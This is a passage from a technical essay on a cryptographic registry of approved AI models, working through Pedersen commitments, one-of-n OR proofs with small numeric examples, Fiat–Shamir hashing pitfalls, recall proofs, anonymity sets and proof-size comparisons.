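This makes the choice of h important. A registrar that picked x first and published h = g^x could help a favoured deployer cheat without leaving any trace in the registry. Groth and Kohlweiss (2015) point out in *One-Out-of-Many Proofs* that a publicly verifiable procedure, such as one based on a hash function, can generate these elements without such a trapdoor. For example, the registrar could hash its name and the year to a group element, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

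### From the naive statement to the deployment commitment

The simplest statement for a deployer to prove is that it knows an opening of one of the forty commitments. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* (Villar, 2025) describes a sigma protocol for proving knowledge of an opening of a single commitment, and OR-composition extends it to proving knowledge of an opening of at least one of the forty.

This statement does not depend on which model is in service. A company that registered entry 17 will always know m₁₇ and r₁₇, so if it replaces the approved model with an unapproved one, it can still truthfully prove that it knows an opening of one of the forty entries. A company with two approved models could switch between their entries without the hospital noticing. Later evidence about what the servers run would also have no fixed value to refer to.

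The deployment commitment provides that value. In Pedersen form it is D = g^m · h^s, where m is the digest and s the fresh random number. Dividing D by a registry entry gives

D/Cᵢ = g^(m − mᵢ) · h^(s − rᵢ).

If the two digests are equal, the power of g disappears and the quotient is h^ρ, where ρ = s − rᵢ. If they differ, a power of g remains, and the deployer cannot express the quotient as a power of h unless it can work out x. The deployer should therefore prove that it knows a number ρ with

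D/Cᵢ = h^ρ, for some i from 1 to n.

This is the one-of-n Schnorr proof with h in place of g and the n quotients as the public values. The verifier computes the quotients from D and the published registry, so the deployer cannot supply false ones.

The same idea appears in several systems for private payments. Groth and Kohlweiss show that a committed value is on a public list by dividing the commitment by each listed value and proving that one of the results is a commitment to 0. *Curve Trees* (Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp, 2023) gives a way to prove that a commitment is a "rerandomization" of some member of a public set, meaning that it has the same content but fresh randomness. D is a rerandomization of Cᵢ in this sense. In the cryptocurrency design described in Firo's *Lelantus Sparks with Curve Trees Implementation Notes*, a spender publishes a fresh "offset" commitment and proves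 that it differs from some listed one by a commitment to 0. These systems use more compact proofs than the 1994 method, but they prove essentially the relation a registry needs.

### A registry with three models

The group from the Schnorr example, multiplication modulo 23 with g = 2 and q = 11, is small enough to check by hand. Let h = 3. The registrar approves three models with the digests 4, 7 and 9 and uses the random values 3, 5 and 4, respectively. The first commitment is 2⁴ · 3³ = 432, which is 18 modulo 23. The other two are 8 and 3.

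The deployer runs model 2. It picks s = 9 and publishes D = 2⁷ · 3⁹, which is 4. The quotients D/Cᵢ are 13, 12 and 9. The deployer knows that the second is 3⁴, because ρ = 9 − 5 = 4.

It simulates the other two branches. For branch 1, it picks the challenge 5 and the response 7, then solves for the first message, a₁ = 3⁷ · 13^(−5) = 12. For branch 3, it picks the challenge 2 and the response 1, which gives a₃ = 3 · 9^(−2) = 6. For branch 2, it picks u = 6 and computes a₂ = 3⁶ = 16. It sends 12, 16 and 6 to the hospital.

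The hospital replies with the challenge 10. The branch challenges must add up to 10, so the challenge for branch 2 is 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. The response is 6 + 3 · 4 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest mᵢ (secret) | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Randomness rᵢ (secret) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Commitment Cᵢ | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Quotient D/Cᵢ | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| First message aᵢ | 12 | 16 | 6 |
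| Branch challenge cᵢ | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Response tᵢ | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The hospital checks that 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 and that h^(tᵢ) = aᵢ · (D/Cᵢ)^(cᵢ) in each branch:

- Branch 1: 3⁷ = 2, and 12 · 13⁵ = 2.
- Branch 2: 3⁷ = 2, and 16 · 12³ = 2.
- Branch 3: 3¹ = 3, and 6 · 9² = 3.

To see that the deployer must know ρ, suppose one could rewind it to the moment after it sent the first messages and give it the challenge 1 instead. The simulated branches stay as they are, so the challenge for branch 2 becomes 1 − 5 − 2 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11, and the response becomes 6 + 5 · 4 = 26, which is 4. The two responses in branch 2 give

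ρ = (7 − 4) / (3 − 5) = 3/(−2) = 4, modulo 11.

The example also shows how D conceals the entry. The number 4 equals 2⁷ · 3⁹, but it also equals 2⁴ · 3⁸ and 2⁹ · 3⁶, so D is an equally good commitment to any of the three registered digests. The registrar knows every digest and possibly every rᵢ, yet it cannot tell which model the deployer meant, because it does not know s. (The deployer does have to choose s freshly. If it reused r₂ = 5, then D would equal C₂ and everyone would see the match.)

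For the same reason, each of the three quotients is a power of h. The first is 3⁵ and the third is 3². Every entry therefore has a witness, which makes witness indistinguishability a meaningful guarantee here. In a group of 11 elements, anybody can find all three witnesses by trial. In a group of about 2^256 elements, the deployer can find only the one it constructed.

### Why D cannot hold an unapproved digest

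Because D is consistent with every digest, a hospital might worry that the deployer will pass the membership proof and later open D to the digest of an unapproved model. The binding property prevents this. Campanelli and colleagues use the argument for this as one step in the security proof for their own system.

Suppose a deployer can do both. Its membership proof means that one could extract an entry i and a number ρ from it by rewinding, so D = Cᵢ · h^ρ. The registry entry is Cᵢ = g^(mᵢ) · h^(rᵢ), which gives D = g^(mᵢ) · h^(rᵢ + ρ). But the deployer can also write D = g^(m′) · h^(s′) for an unapproved digest m′. These are two openings of one commitment, so

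x = (mᵢ − m′) / (s′ − rᵢ − ρ), modulo q.

The deployer would have solved a discrete logarithm problem that nobody is supposed to be able to solve.

In the three-model registry, D = 4 also equals 2⁵ · 3¹, which is an opening to the unapproved digest 5. Someone who knew both this opening and the honest one could compute (7 − 5)/(1 − 9) = 2/(−8), which is 8 modulo 11, and 2⁸ equals 3 in this group.

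The argument uses mᵢ and rᵢ, so it works only if somebody knows an opening of every entry and knows that the digest inside is approved. Campanelli and colleagues include the first condition in their definition of security, which requires every commitment on the list to come from a known value and known randomness. In practice, the registrar has to ensure this at enrolment.

If the registrar does not check that the commitment matches the model it tests, a developer can submit a safe model for testing together with a commitment to the digest of a different, untested model. The registrar approves the first model and publishes the commitment. The developer can then run the untested model and produce a valid proof of membership, because D matches a registry entry, and no verifier could detect the fraud from the proof.

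To prevent this, the registrar hashes the file it tested, takes the developer's rᵢ and checks that g^(mᵢ) · h^(rᵢ) equals the submitted commitment. If the developer wants to keep rᵢ secret, it can instead give a Schnorr proof that it knows the exponent in Cᵢ/g^(mᵢ) = h^(rᵢ). Either way, the digest has to come from the registrar's own copy of the file. Villar describes a similar check for public keys, in which a certification authority asks the holder to prove knowledge of the secret key. For models, proving knowledge of some opening would not be enough, because the dishonest developer in the example knows an opening too.

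### Making sure that the prover can open D

The membership proof described so far is weak because anybody can produce one. Campanelli and colleagues note that a person can rerandomise a Pedersen commitment without knowing what is in it. A company with no connection to any approved model could take C₁₇ from the public registry, pick a random ρ and publish D = C₁₇ · h^ρ. It would pass because it knows ρ, even though it does not know the digest in D and could never open D.

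Such a D would be useless for any later proof that needs an opening. But if the hospital accepts only the membership proof, it learns almost nothing about the company that sent it.

The deployer should therefore also prove that it can open D, using the protocol that Villar describes. The deployer picks two random numbers v and w and sends a₀ = g^v · h^w with its other first messages. After receiving the challenge c, it responds with v + cm and w + cs. The verifier checks that g raised to the first response, times h raised to the second, equals a₀ · D^c. Both parts of the proof use the same c, so the deployer has to answer both at once. This adds only a₀ and two responses to the proof.

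In the three-model registry, v = 9 and w = 10 give a₀ = 2. For a challenge of 10, the responses are 9 + 10 · 7 = 79 and 10 + 10 · 9 = 100, which are 2 and 1 modulo 11. The check passes because 2² · 3¹ and 2 · 4¹⁰ are both 12 modulo 23.

If a deployer passes the combined proof, one could extract m and s from the deployer using one part of the proof, and i and ρ using the other. By the binding argument, m must equal mᵢ, and subtracting ρ from s gives rᵢ. The deployer must therefore know the entry, the digest and both random values, which are everything a membership proof requires in the witness.

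As a result, rᵢ acts rather like a password. The company that tried to borrow C₁₇ would now fail because it lacks r₁₇, even if model 17 is free to download and the company can compute the model's digest. A developer can give r₁₇ to the deployers it has licensed, but it cannot stop them from passing it on.

### What goes into the hash

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the deployer has to hash the whole public statement, which here means g, h, all the registry commitments and D. It should also hash details of the occasion, so that nobody can reuse a valid proof on another occasion.

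Cramer and colleagues observed in 1994 that hashing a message together with the first messages of their proofs turns the proofs into digital signatures. According to Villar, such a proof means that the prover knows the witness and also agrees on the message. For a registry, the message could contain the registry's version number, a nonce (a random number that the verifier uses only once), the identity of the service and the date. In the draft standard by Orrù and Yun, these four items would go into the session identifier. A deployer would in effect sign a statement that service X, answering nonce N on 3 March, stands by commitment D under version 12 of the registry.

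Omitting D would do the most damage, because a deployer could then use the same trick as the forger in Schoenmakers's exercise. *How Not to Prove Yourself*, by Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, calls the transform weak if it hashes only the first messages and strong if it also hashes the statement.

Suppose that the hash in the three-model registry leaves out D. A forger who knows the opening of C₁ picks a₁ = g³ · h² = 3, a₂ = h⁴ = 12 and a₃ = h⁷ = 2, and the hash of these messages turns out to be 5. The forger assigns the whole challenge to branch 1 and 0 to the other two, and then computes D = C₁ · g^(−3/5) · h = 6. The responses 7, 4 and 7 pass all three checks, but D is 2¹⁰ · 3⁴, a commitment to the digest 10, which is not in the registry. The forger can also open D, so the extra proof from the previous section would not stop the attack. The forger cannot choose the digest, so in a real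 group it would almost certainly match no model, but the hospital could not tell this from the membership proof.

Hashing the quotients instead of D and the commitments would also be a mistake. Multiplying D and every Cᵢ by the same group element leaves the quotients unchanged, so one proof would be valid for two different registries.

The version number matters when the registrar changes something other than the commitments. Removing or replacing an entry changes the quotients, so an old proof fails against the new list even without a version number. But the registrar might keep all forty commitments and tighten the conditions of approval, for example by requiring every deployer to accept a new audit clause before proving membership again. A proof made under version 12 would then still pass under version 13 unless the hash included the version number.

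A nonce stops the reuse of recorded proofs. Without one, a company that is a customer of the deployer could store the D and proof it received and present them to its own customers as evidence about its own service. If each customer sends a new nonce, a recorded proof will not verify, because changing the nonce changes the hash. The nonce does not show that the model is still in service, because a deployer that has switched to another model still knows ρ and can answer any new nonce.

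Nonces alone do not prevent live relaying. A dishonest reseller that receives a nonce from the hospital can pose as a customer of a genuine deployer, forward the nonce, and pass the resulting proof back to the hospital. Schoenmakers compares this attack to an amateur who plays correspondence chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. If the genuine deployer has hashed its own identity into the proof, such as the public key that secures its connections, the hospital will notice that the proof belongs to a different service from the one it is talking to.

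When a deployer posts a proof on its website, no verifier supplies a nonce, but the date stops anyone from presenting last year's proof as today's. However, the deployer writes the date itself, so on the last day of a licence it could prepare a dated proof for every day of the coming year. To prevent this, the hash would need to include a value that nobody could have known in advance, such as a verifier's nonce or a random value that a public service releases each day.

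Even careful designers have made mistakes with this step. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2020), in *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again*, found that the electronic voting system Belenios avoided the weak form of the transform, but an attacker who had corrupted both the voting server and the trustees who decrypt the result could still fake a proof. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild* classifies the pitfalls that occur in practice and reports several case studies of most of them in prominent open-source projects. A registrar would do well to specify the exact input to the hash, so that deployers do not each choose their own.

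### Why not simply publish SHA-256 digests?

A list of plain SHA-256 digests would be simpler to publish than a list of Pedersen commitments, but harder to prove things about, because sigma protocols depend on a structure that SHA-256 lacks. Schnorr's protocol, for example, works because adding exponents corresponds to multiplying group elements. The IRTF's draft standard calls functions with this structure linear maps.

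SHA-256 is designed to scramble its input, so the digests of two files reveal nothing useful about the digest of any combination of them. A deployer would therefore have to use a general-purpose proof system to prove that it holds a file with a listed digest, and translate every bit operation of the hash into arithmetic.

In their conference slides, Campanelli and colleagues compare ways to prove membership in a large set arranged as a tree of hashes. The version with SHA-256 takes about 800,000 constraints, which are roughly the multiplications that the proof has to cover. A hash built from Pedersen commitments takes about 45,000, and their own construction takes 4,668. If the tree has 32 levels, as in the paper's main comparison, each use of SHA-256 takes about 25,000 constraints. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and a 100-gigabyte file of weights contains about 1.6 billion of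 them. At that rate, a proof about the whole file would need about 40 trillion constraints.

The Pedersen registry avoids this because the registrar hashes the file once, in the open, and all later proofs use the digest as an ordinary number.

The registry could still use a public list of digests, with a proof that takes little computation. The deployer would publish D as before and prove that D/g^(mᵢ) = h^s for some listed mᵢ, using the kind of membership proof that Groth and Kohlweiss describe. D would still hide which entry is in service. However, anyone with a copy of a model could look it up in the registry and see whether it is approved. Worse, the list would contain no secret rᵢ, so any company could commit to one of the published digests and pass the proof without the developer's involvement.

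The registrar could restore the secrecy by combining each digest with a random value and publishing the SHA-256 hash of the result. Schoenmakers describes commitments of this kind, which are secure if the hash function is. But the deployer would again have to prove a statement about SHA-256's internal computation. The proof would be feasible this time because the input is short, but it would take tens of thousands of constraints instead of a few exponentiations per entry.

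### What a quantum computer would change

A large quantum computer could compute x, the discrete logarithm of h. Binding would fail at once. A deployer that had committed to m with randomness s could open D to any other digest m′ by using

s′ = s + (m − m′)/x, modulo q.

In the small example, where x = 8, moving from digest 7 to digest 5 gives s′ = 9 + 2/8, which is 1 modulo 11. This is the dishonest opening of D from before.

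Soundness would fail as well. Every quotient D/Cᵢ is a power of h, and a quantum computer could find the exponent. A deployer with one could commit to the digest of an unapproved model, compute a valid ρ for any registry entry and pass the check while following the protocol. It could also prove that it can open D, because it made D itself.

The entry would stay hidden because neither the hiding of D nor the witness indistinguishability of the proof depends on limits on an attacker's computing power. A rival that stored every D and every proof until it had a quantum computer would still learn nothing from them about which model had been in service.

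Other commitments, such as the ElGamal-type commitment Schoenmakers gives, have the opposite strengths. His consists of the pair g^r and h^(r + m), where m is the digest. The pair fits only one digest, so binding holds even against a quantum computer, but a quantum computer could calculate both exponents and subtract to find m. No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, because if only one digest fits, someone with unlimited computing power can search for it.

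For a registry whose entries must stay secret for many years, a quantum attack would probably do less harm to the Pedersen version. Old records would stay secret permanently, and the registrar can move to a quantum-resistant scheme once the threat becomes serious. Earlier proofs would remain useful as evidence only if a trusted timestamp showed when the deployer made them, since a quantum computer could forge new proofs with old dates.

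## What does hiding the registry entry add, and do simpler tools suffice?

The Pedersen commitment hides the digest, and the weights never enter the proof. The OR proof hides only which of the forty registry commitments matches the deployment commitment D. A deployer willing to name its entry can therefore drop the OR proof and still keep its model secret.

Suppose the deployer is allowed to reveal that it runs entry 17. The registrar signs C₁₇ together with the conditions of approval. The deployer shows the hospital the signed commitment and proves that it knows the opening, which a company that had merely copied the entry could not do. C₁₇ then serves as the deployment commitment, and later evidence about the servers can refer to it. A Schnorr-type signature takes 64 bytes and the proof of opening takes 96 (one challenge and two responses), however long the registry is. *privacy without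 snarks* (Rebekah, 2022) similarly notes that, for lists of public keys, a plain list and an ordinary digital signature are enough if nobody needs privacy.

If a deployer names entry 17, the number alone does not identify the model, because the commitment hides the digest. Naming the entry does reveal whatever the registry publishes beside the commitment, such as the developer's name, the approval date or a test report. It also shows that two deployers who both name entry 17 run the same model, and that a deployer who moves from 17 to 23 has changed models.

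A signature can also hide the entry from the hospital. The deployer makes a fresh D and opens it to the registrar, who checks the digest against the approved models and signs D. The hospital then sees a signed commitment that looks unrelated to any entry. But the registrar learns which model every deployer runs and has to sign every new D. The OR proof keeps the entry secret from the registrar too and lets the deployer make a new D without asking anyone. If the registrar is a regulator that inspects deployers anyway, those advantages may not matter much.

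### Reasons to hide the entry

A developer may want a few customers to try an approved model before announcing it. If the registry lists names and dates, pointing to the model's entry would effectively announce it. The OR proof avoids this, but when a new commitment appears in the registry, rivals still learn that somebody has a new model.

Security can also be a reason to hide the entry. If an attacker knows that a bank's fraud filter runs on a freely downloadable model, they can download it and test tricks on it in private until one works. Hiding the entry prevents this private testing, at least until the attacker guesses the model.

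A case from March 2026 shows why a vendor might want to hide its supplier. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 as its own model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), the company had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, without saying so. The arrangement was legitimate. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor had access through a hosting company under "an authorized commercial partnership". The Decoder thinks Cursor most likely kept quiet to avoid conceding that it could not build a frontier model of its own. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss".

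A registry entry for Kimi K2.5 would not have covered Composer 2, because Cursor had trained the model further, which changed its digest. Cursor would have needed its own entry, and hiding that entry would have helped conceal the supplier only if the registry recorded which model each entry was derived from. A vendor that serves somebody else's model unchanged has more to gain from an OR proof. Its customers may reasonably ask why they should accept the secrecy, since avoiding commercial embarrassment is a weaker reason than protecting a bank's security.

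### How many entries the hospital would really consider

The anonymity set is the set of registry entries that, as far as the verifier can tell, could be the deployed model's. An OR proof over forty entries gives an anonymity set of forty only if the hospital knows nothing else that would rule any out, and in practice it knows a good deal.

Suppose the registry lists the developer of each model, and the hospital has a contract with a provider that owns entries 8, 17 and 31 and sells only its own models. This rules out the other 37 entries, so each of the three has a one in three chance of being the deployed model, instead of one in forty. Suppose also that entry 8 is a large model, 17 a medium one and 31 a small one, and that the answers arrive quickly. If one in twenty deployments of the large model is this fast, five in twenty of the medium one and fourteen in twenty of the small one, the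 chances become 5% for entry 8, 25% for entry 17 and 70% for entry 31.

The proof leaks none of this, but because of it the provider gains almost nothing from the other 37 branches. A proof over its own three entries would hide just as much and take 192 bytes instead of 2,560. A provider with a single entry might as well use the registrar's signature. The long list is useful mainly to deployers that license models from several developers, because a deployer's name does not reveal which model it runs.

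Price narrows the list in a similar way. Composer 2 cost $2.50 per million output tokens (word fragments) when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, so a customer could reasonably have concluded that Cursor wasn't reselling Claude. But companies sometimes sell below cost. The Decoder cites a reported Cursor estimate that a $200 monthly subscription to Anthropic's coding tool can use about $5,000 worth of computing. Writing style is harder to disguise. The hospital can send the same hundred questions to the deployed model and to every candidate it has access to, then compare the answers.

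Sometimes an observer can find out which model is deployed without having to infer it. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how, within hours of the launch, a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and found the base model's identifier in a request. Even a perfect membership proof would not have prevented this leak.

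The deployer can also shrink the set by reusing D. If every customer receives the same D and one of them identifies the model, the others can learn which model it is. If the deployer changes D only when it changes models, the date of the change is also public. The deployer can avoid both problems by making a fresh D for each customer and replacing it on a fixed schedule. Customers then learn nothing by comparing their commitments.

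The hospital may want to know that this month's model is the same as last month's, which fresh commitments hide. The deployer can prove this without naming the model. If D and D′ hold the same digest, then D/D′ = h^(s − s′), and a single Schnorr proof that the deployer knows the exponent is enough. Orrù and colleagues limit linking in a comparable way in their system for volunteers who measure internet censorship. Each volunteer's app derives one pseudonym per country and network, so the server can link a volunteer's uploads from the same network but not across networks.

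### Recall, tracing and liability

Secrecy about models has drawbacks for other people. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes a model far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. They grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

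The investigation shows how hard a recall could be. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Spending records are little help in finding such models, because DoorDash and Airbnb had paid the developers nothing.

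Suppose the registrar discovers a dangerous flaw in entry 23 and removes it. Deployers of that model can no longer produce a valid proof against the new list, so customers will find out when they next ask for one. Until then, the registrar cannot warn the affected hospitals, because it does not know which they are. Hidden entries also make it hard to notice patterns early. If three hospitals report the same wrong answer about the same drug, the registrar cannot easily see that their three providers all run model 23.

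Cryptography can repair part of this. The registrar can publish the recalled digest, b, and ask every deployer to prove that its old deployment commitment held something else. Orrù and colleagues include a proof of this kind in their software. The deployer shows that it knows numbers y and z with

g = (D/g^b)^y · h^z.

If D holds the digest m, the quotient D/g^b contains the factor g^(m − b). When m differs from b, the deployer can raise the quotient to the power y = 1/(m − b), which turns that factor into g, and multiply by h^z, with z chosen to cancel the remaining power of h. When m equals b, the quotient has no factor of g, and the deployer would have to find a discrete logarithm that nobody knows. In the three-model registry, D = 4 holds the digest 7. If the registrar recalls the digest 4, then D/g⁴ is 6, and y = 4 and z = 8 work because 6⁴ · 3⁸ = 2 modulo 23. An unaffected deployer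 can prove in 96 bytes that its model is not the recalled one, without revealing which model it runs. If a deployer refuses to provide this proof, its customers have good reason to be suspicious.

To decide liability when a patient sues, a court may need to know who developed the model. The deployer can answer by revealing its entry number and ρ, and anyone can check that D = Cᵢ · h^ρ. In the small registry, the deployer would reveal entry 2 and ρ = 4, and 8 · 3⁴ is indeed 4 modulo 23. The deployer can't name a different entry, by the binding argument from the previous section, and the digest stays secret. But this works only if the deployer cooperates and has kept its random numbers, and a bankrupt company may have done neither.

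A legal duty to disclose would conflict with hidden entries more directly. Reuters reported in November 2026 that officials had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). A company that does not use one could prove this about its committed model by running the OR proof over only the entries from non-Chinese developers. A company that does use one would have to give up at least part of its anonymity, and if the rule required the model's name, an OR proof would no longer hide anything.

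### Giving an authority the power to open

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of anonymous signature by whether anyone can identify the signer. Attema, Cramer and Fehr, in *Compressing Proofs of k-Out-Of-n Partial Knowledge*, describe both as applications of OR-type proofs. With a ring signature, the signer proves that it holds the secret key for one of the public keys on a list, and there is no mechanism for finding out which one. With a group signature, a designated manager can identify the signer. A ring signature over developers' keys would also prove less than a registry needs, because it would show that some approved developer signed D but not that D holds an approved digest.

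The OR proof for a registry behaves like a ring signature. Adding an encrypted copy of the entry gives it a manager, an authority that can reveal which entry was used. The steps here are derived from standard parts, not taken from a published registry scheme. The authority picks a secret y and publishes Y = g^y. The deployer picks a random k and sends D along with E₁ = g^k and E₂ = Y^k · Cᵢ, which together are an ElGamal encryption of its registry commitment Cᵢ. Branch i of the OR proof must now show that the deployer knows ρ and k such that D/Cᵢ = h^ρ, E₁ = g^k and E₂/Cᵢ = Y^k, so the encrypted entry has to be the one that matches D. Given a court order, the authority computes E₂/E₁^y to obtain Cᵢ.

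If y = 6 in the small registry, then Y = 18. With k = 3, the deployer of model 2 sends E₁ = 8 and E₂ = 12. The authority computes 8⁶ = 13 and divides 12 by 13 to get 8, the commitment in entry 2.

Each branch needs a second response, so the proof grows from 64 to 96 bytes per entry, which is 3,840 bytes for forty entries. More seriously, the entry is no longer hidden unconditionally. Anyone who steals y can open every proof ever made, and so can anyone who stored the proofs and later obtains a large quantum computer. Splitting y among several bodies, so that no single one can decrypt, reduces the risk of theft but not the risk from quantum computers.

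The registrar could instead issue the deployer an anonymous credential on the digest, and the deployer would later prove that it holds one without showing the digest. The size of this proof does not depend on the number of approved models. Only someone with the issuer's secret key can check the type of credential that Orrù and colleagues implement, so the hospital would have to ask the registrar to verify each proof or use a type that anyone can verify. Credentials also have no built-in way to open a proof, so the system would need an encrypted entry like the one above.

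### Shorter proofs for longer lists

The OR proof contains a 32-byte challenge and a 32-byte response for each registry entry, so it takes 640 bytes for 10 entries, 64 kB for 1,000 and 6.4 MB for 100,000. The proof that the deployer can open D adds 64 bytes regardless of the registry's size.

Avitabile, Botta and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Partial Knowledge for Overlapping CNF Formulae*, write that modern applications require proofs that communicate less than the 1994 OR proof. The best-known alternative for one-of-n statements is Groth and Kohlweiss's proof, which grows only with the logarithm of n. It uses the same quotients D/Cᵢ as the OR proof, but the deployer commits to the binary digits of its entry's number and proves that each digit is 0 or 1, instead of running a branch for every entry.

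With four entries, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, a deployer at entry 01 answers the verifier's challenge x with two numbers, f₁ = a₁ for the digit 0 and f₂ = x + a₂ for the digit 1. Here a₁ and a₂ are random numbers that conceal the digits. The verifier calculates an exponent for every entry by multiplying one factor per digit, using f where the entry has a 1 and x − f where it has a 0:

- 00 gets (x − a₁) · (−a₂)
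- 01 gets (x − a₁) · (x + a₂)
- 10 gets a₁ · (−a₂)
- 11 gets a₁ · (x + a₂)

Only the exponent of the deployer's own entry contains x². The verifier cannot tell which exponent this is, because it has only the exponents' values, not their formulas. The verifier raises each quotient to its exponent and multiplies the results. Before learning x, the deployer sent commitments that cancel the terms with lower powers of x, leaving only the quotient of entry 01 raised to x². The deployer can pass the final check only if that quotient is a power of h whose exponent it knows.

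This proof needs 4 log₂ n group elements and 3 log₂ n + 1 numbers, with the logarithm rounded up. Like the OR proof, it relies only on the difficulty of discrete logarithms, needs no trusted setup, and hides the entry even from an observer with unlimited computing power if it uses Pedersen commitments. Its soundness proof is more complicated because extracting the witness requires log₂ n + 1 answers instead of two.

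In later work, Ronald Cramer, Attema and colleagues explain that the 1994 protocol can't simply be compressed, because its last message contains n branch challenges and the verifier has to check that they are consistent. Their protocol replaces those challenges with multipliers, which are the values of a polynomial at the n entries. The prover picks a polynomial of degree n − 1 that equals 1 at 0 and is zero at every entry it cannot prove. It commits to the whole polynomial in one group element, then proves an equation for each entry that holds trivially if the multiplier is zero. The polynomial has at most n − 1 zeros, so at least one entry has a nonzero multiplier, and the prover needs a real witness for that entry. Known techniques can compress the proof of these equations to logarithmic size.

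With 32 bytes for every number and group element, the published formulas give these proof sizes in bytes:

| Entries | OR proof | One-out-of-many proof | Compressed sigma protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 | 928 | 608 |
| 40 | 2,560 | 1,376 | 864 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 2,272 | 1,376 |
| 100,000 | 6,400,000 | 3,840 | 2,272 |

Attema and colleagues also cite a refinement of the one-out-of-many proof that would take 1,312 bytes for 100,000 entries. *Compressed Σ-Protocol Theory* (Attema, 2023) adapts the compression technique to other foundations, including a lattice problem, which could help a registry that has to move away from discrete logarithms because of quantum computers.

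The shorter proofs save bandwidth but not much computation. In the OR proof, the prover and verifier each compute about two exponentiations per entry. In a one-out-of-many proof, the verifier still has to process every entry, and the prover computes roughly n log₂ n exponentiations for n entries unless it uses a faster method to compute many at once.

To avoid reading the whole list, the verifier needs a short value that represents it. A Merkle tree provides one by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root remains. The deployer uses a SNARK, a short proof that some computation was carried out correctly, to show that its entry and a secret path of hashes lead to that root. Attema and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,400 multiplications per level of the tree in a highly optimised design, or some 24,000 for 100,000 entries. They calculate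 that their own proof is shorter for lists of up to about 9,000 entries if the SNARK's size grows logarithmically. Other SNARKs have a constant size, usually less than a dozen group elements according to Groth and Kohlweiss, but they rest on stronger assumptions and typically need a trusted setup.

An accumulator compresses the list into one number using algebra instead of hashing. The common RSA version needs a large number that nobody can factor, so whoever generates it must delete the factors and convince others that they did. Groth and Kohlweiss report a proof size of about 50,000 bytes for Zerocoin, a 2013 payment design that uses such an accumulator. An OR proof reaches that size at about 780 entries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to accumulators, because much of the Zerocoin proof's size comes from repeating part of the proof many times.

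| Tool | Who can see the entry | Proof size | Relies on | After a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar's signature on an entry | everyone | 64 bytes | the signature scheme | needs an expiry date or a revocation list |
| Registrar's signature on D | registrar | 64 bytes | the signature scheme | needs an expiry date or a revocation list |
| OR proof | nobody | 64n bytes | discrete logarithms | old proofs fail against the new list |
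| One-out-of-many proof | nobody | logarithmic | discrete logarithms | old proofs fail against the new list |
| Compressed sigma protocol | nobody | logarithmic | discrete logarithms | old proofs fail against the new list |
| Merkle path in a SNARK | nobody | constant or logarithmic | the SNARK's assumptions, sometimes a trusted setup | new root, and deployers update their paths |
| RSA accumulator | nobody | constant but large | strong RSA assumption, trusted setup | new value, and deployers update their witnesses |
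| Ring signature | nobody (hides the signer) | linear or logarithmic | usually discrete logarithms | verifiers reject lists with the old key |
| Group signature or credential with an opening authority | opening authority | usually constant | the scheme's assumptions, honest issuer and authority | needs a revocation list or new credentials |

### When the linear cost matters

For the hospital's forty models, the OR proof is about 1.7 kB longer than a compressed one. This is trivial, especially since the deployer needs to send only one membership proof for each D, because later answers can refer to the same commitment.

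A registry could become much longer than forty entries. Every fine-tuned or rounded version of a model has its own digest, and DoorDash alone had 25 families of Chinese models in service. At 1,000 entries, a proof is 64 kB, which is still acceptable if the hospital checks it once a day but would be wasteful to attach to every answer. Airbnb's Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS. Attaching a proof to each would add 5.1 GB a day, compared with 110 MB for compressed proofs.

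The OR proof stops being a sensible default somewhere in the thousands of entries. At 100,000 entries, it takes 6.4 MB and about 200,000 exponentiations each from the prover and the verifier, and a deployer that makes a fresh D for every customer would have to repeat this for each one. A compressed proof solves the bandwidth problem, and the libraries by Orrù and colleagues already support compressed sigma protocols. If the computation is also too slow, the registrar would do better with a Merkle tree or credentials. For registries of up to a few hundred models, the 1994 OR proof needs little bandwidth or computation, and an auditor can understand and check it more easily than any of its shorter replacements.

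## How can the registered weights be tied to the answers users receive?

A membership proof, however compact, does not show that the registered model produced the answers users receive. The hospital's provider can honestly prove that model 17 is on the registry and still send the doctors' questions to a smaller model that costs a tenth as much to run.

To detect this, the hospital needs evidence about the answers themselves. A receipt signed by the provider would add nothing because, as Song points out in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), it comes from the party under suspicion. A proof of which model version is running would be better evidence, and the write-up of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such proofs as apparently tractable with current methods. It adds that developers also have a reason to want them, because they would expose an insider who tampered with a deployed model.

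### How many answers to check

Instead of checking every answer, the hospital can wait for the provider's replies, pick some at random and demand evidence for those. If a share f of the replies came from another model and the hospital checks k replies, the provider goes undetected with probability (1 − f)^k. A provider that swaps the model for one answer in ten has a 1% chance of going undetected after 44 checks. If it swaps the model for one in a hundred, the hospital needs 459 checks for the same confidence. Sampling is nearly useless against someone who tampers with a single answer a year. To catch that, the hospital would need evidence for every reply.

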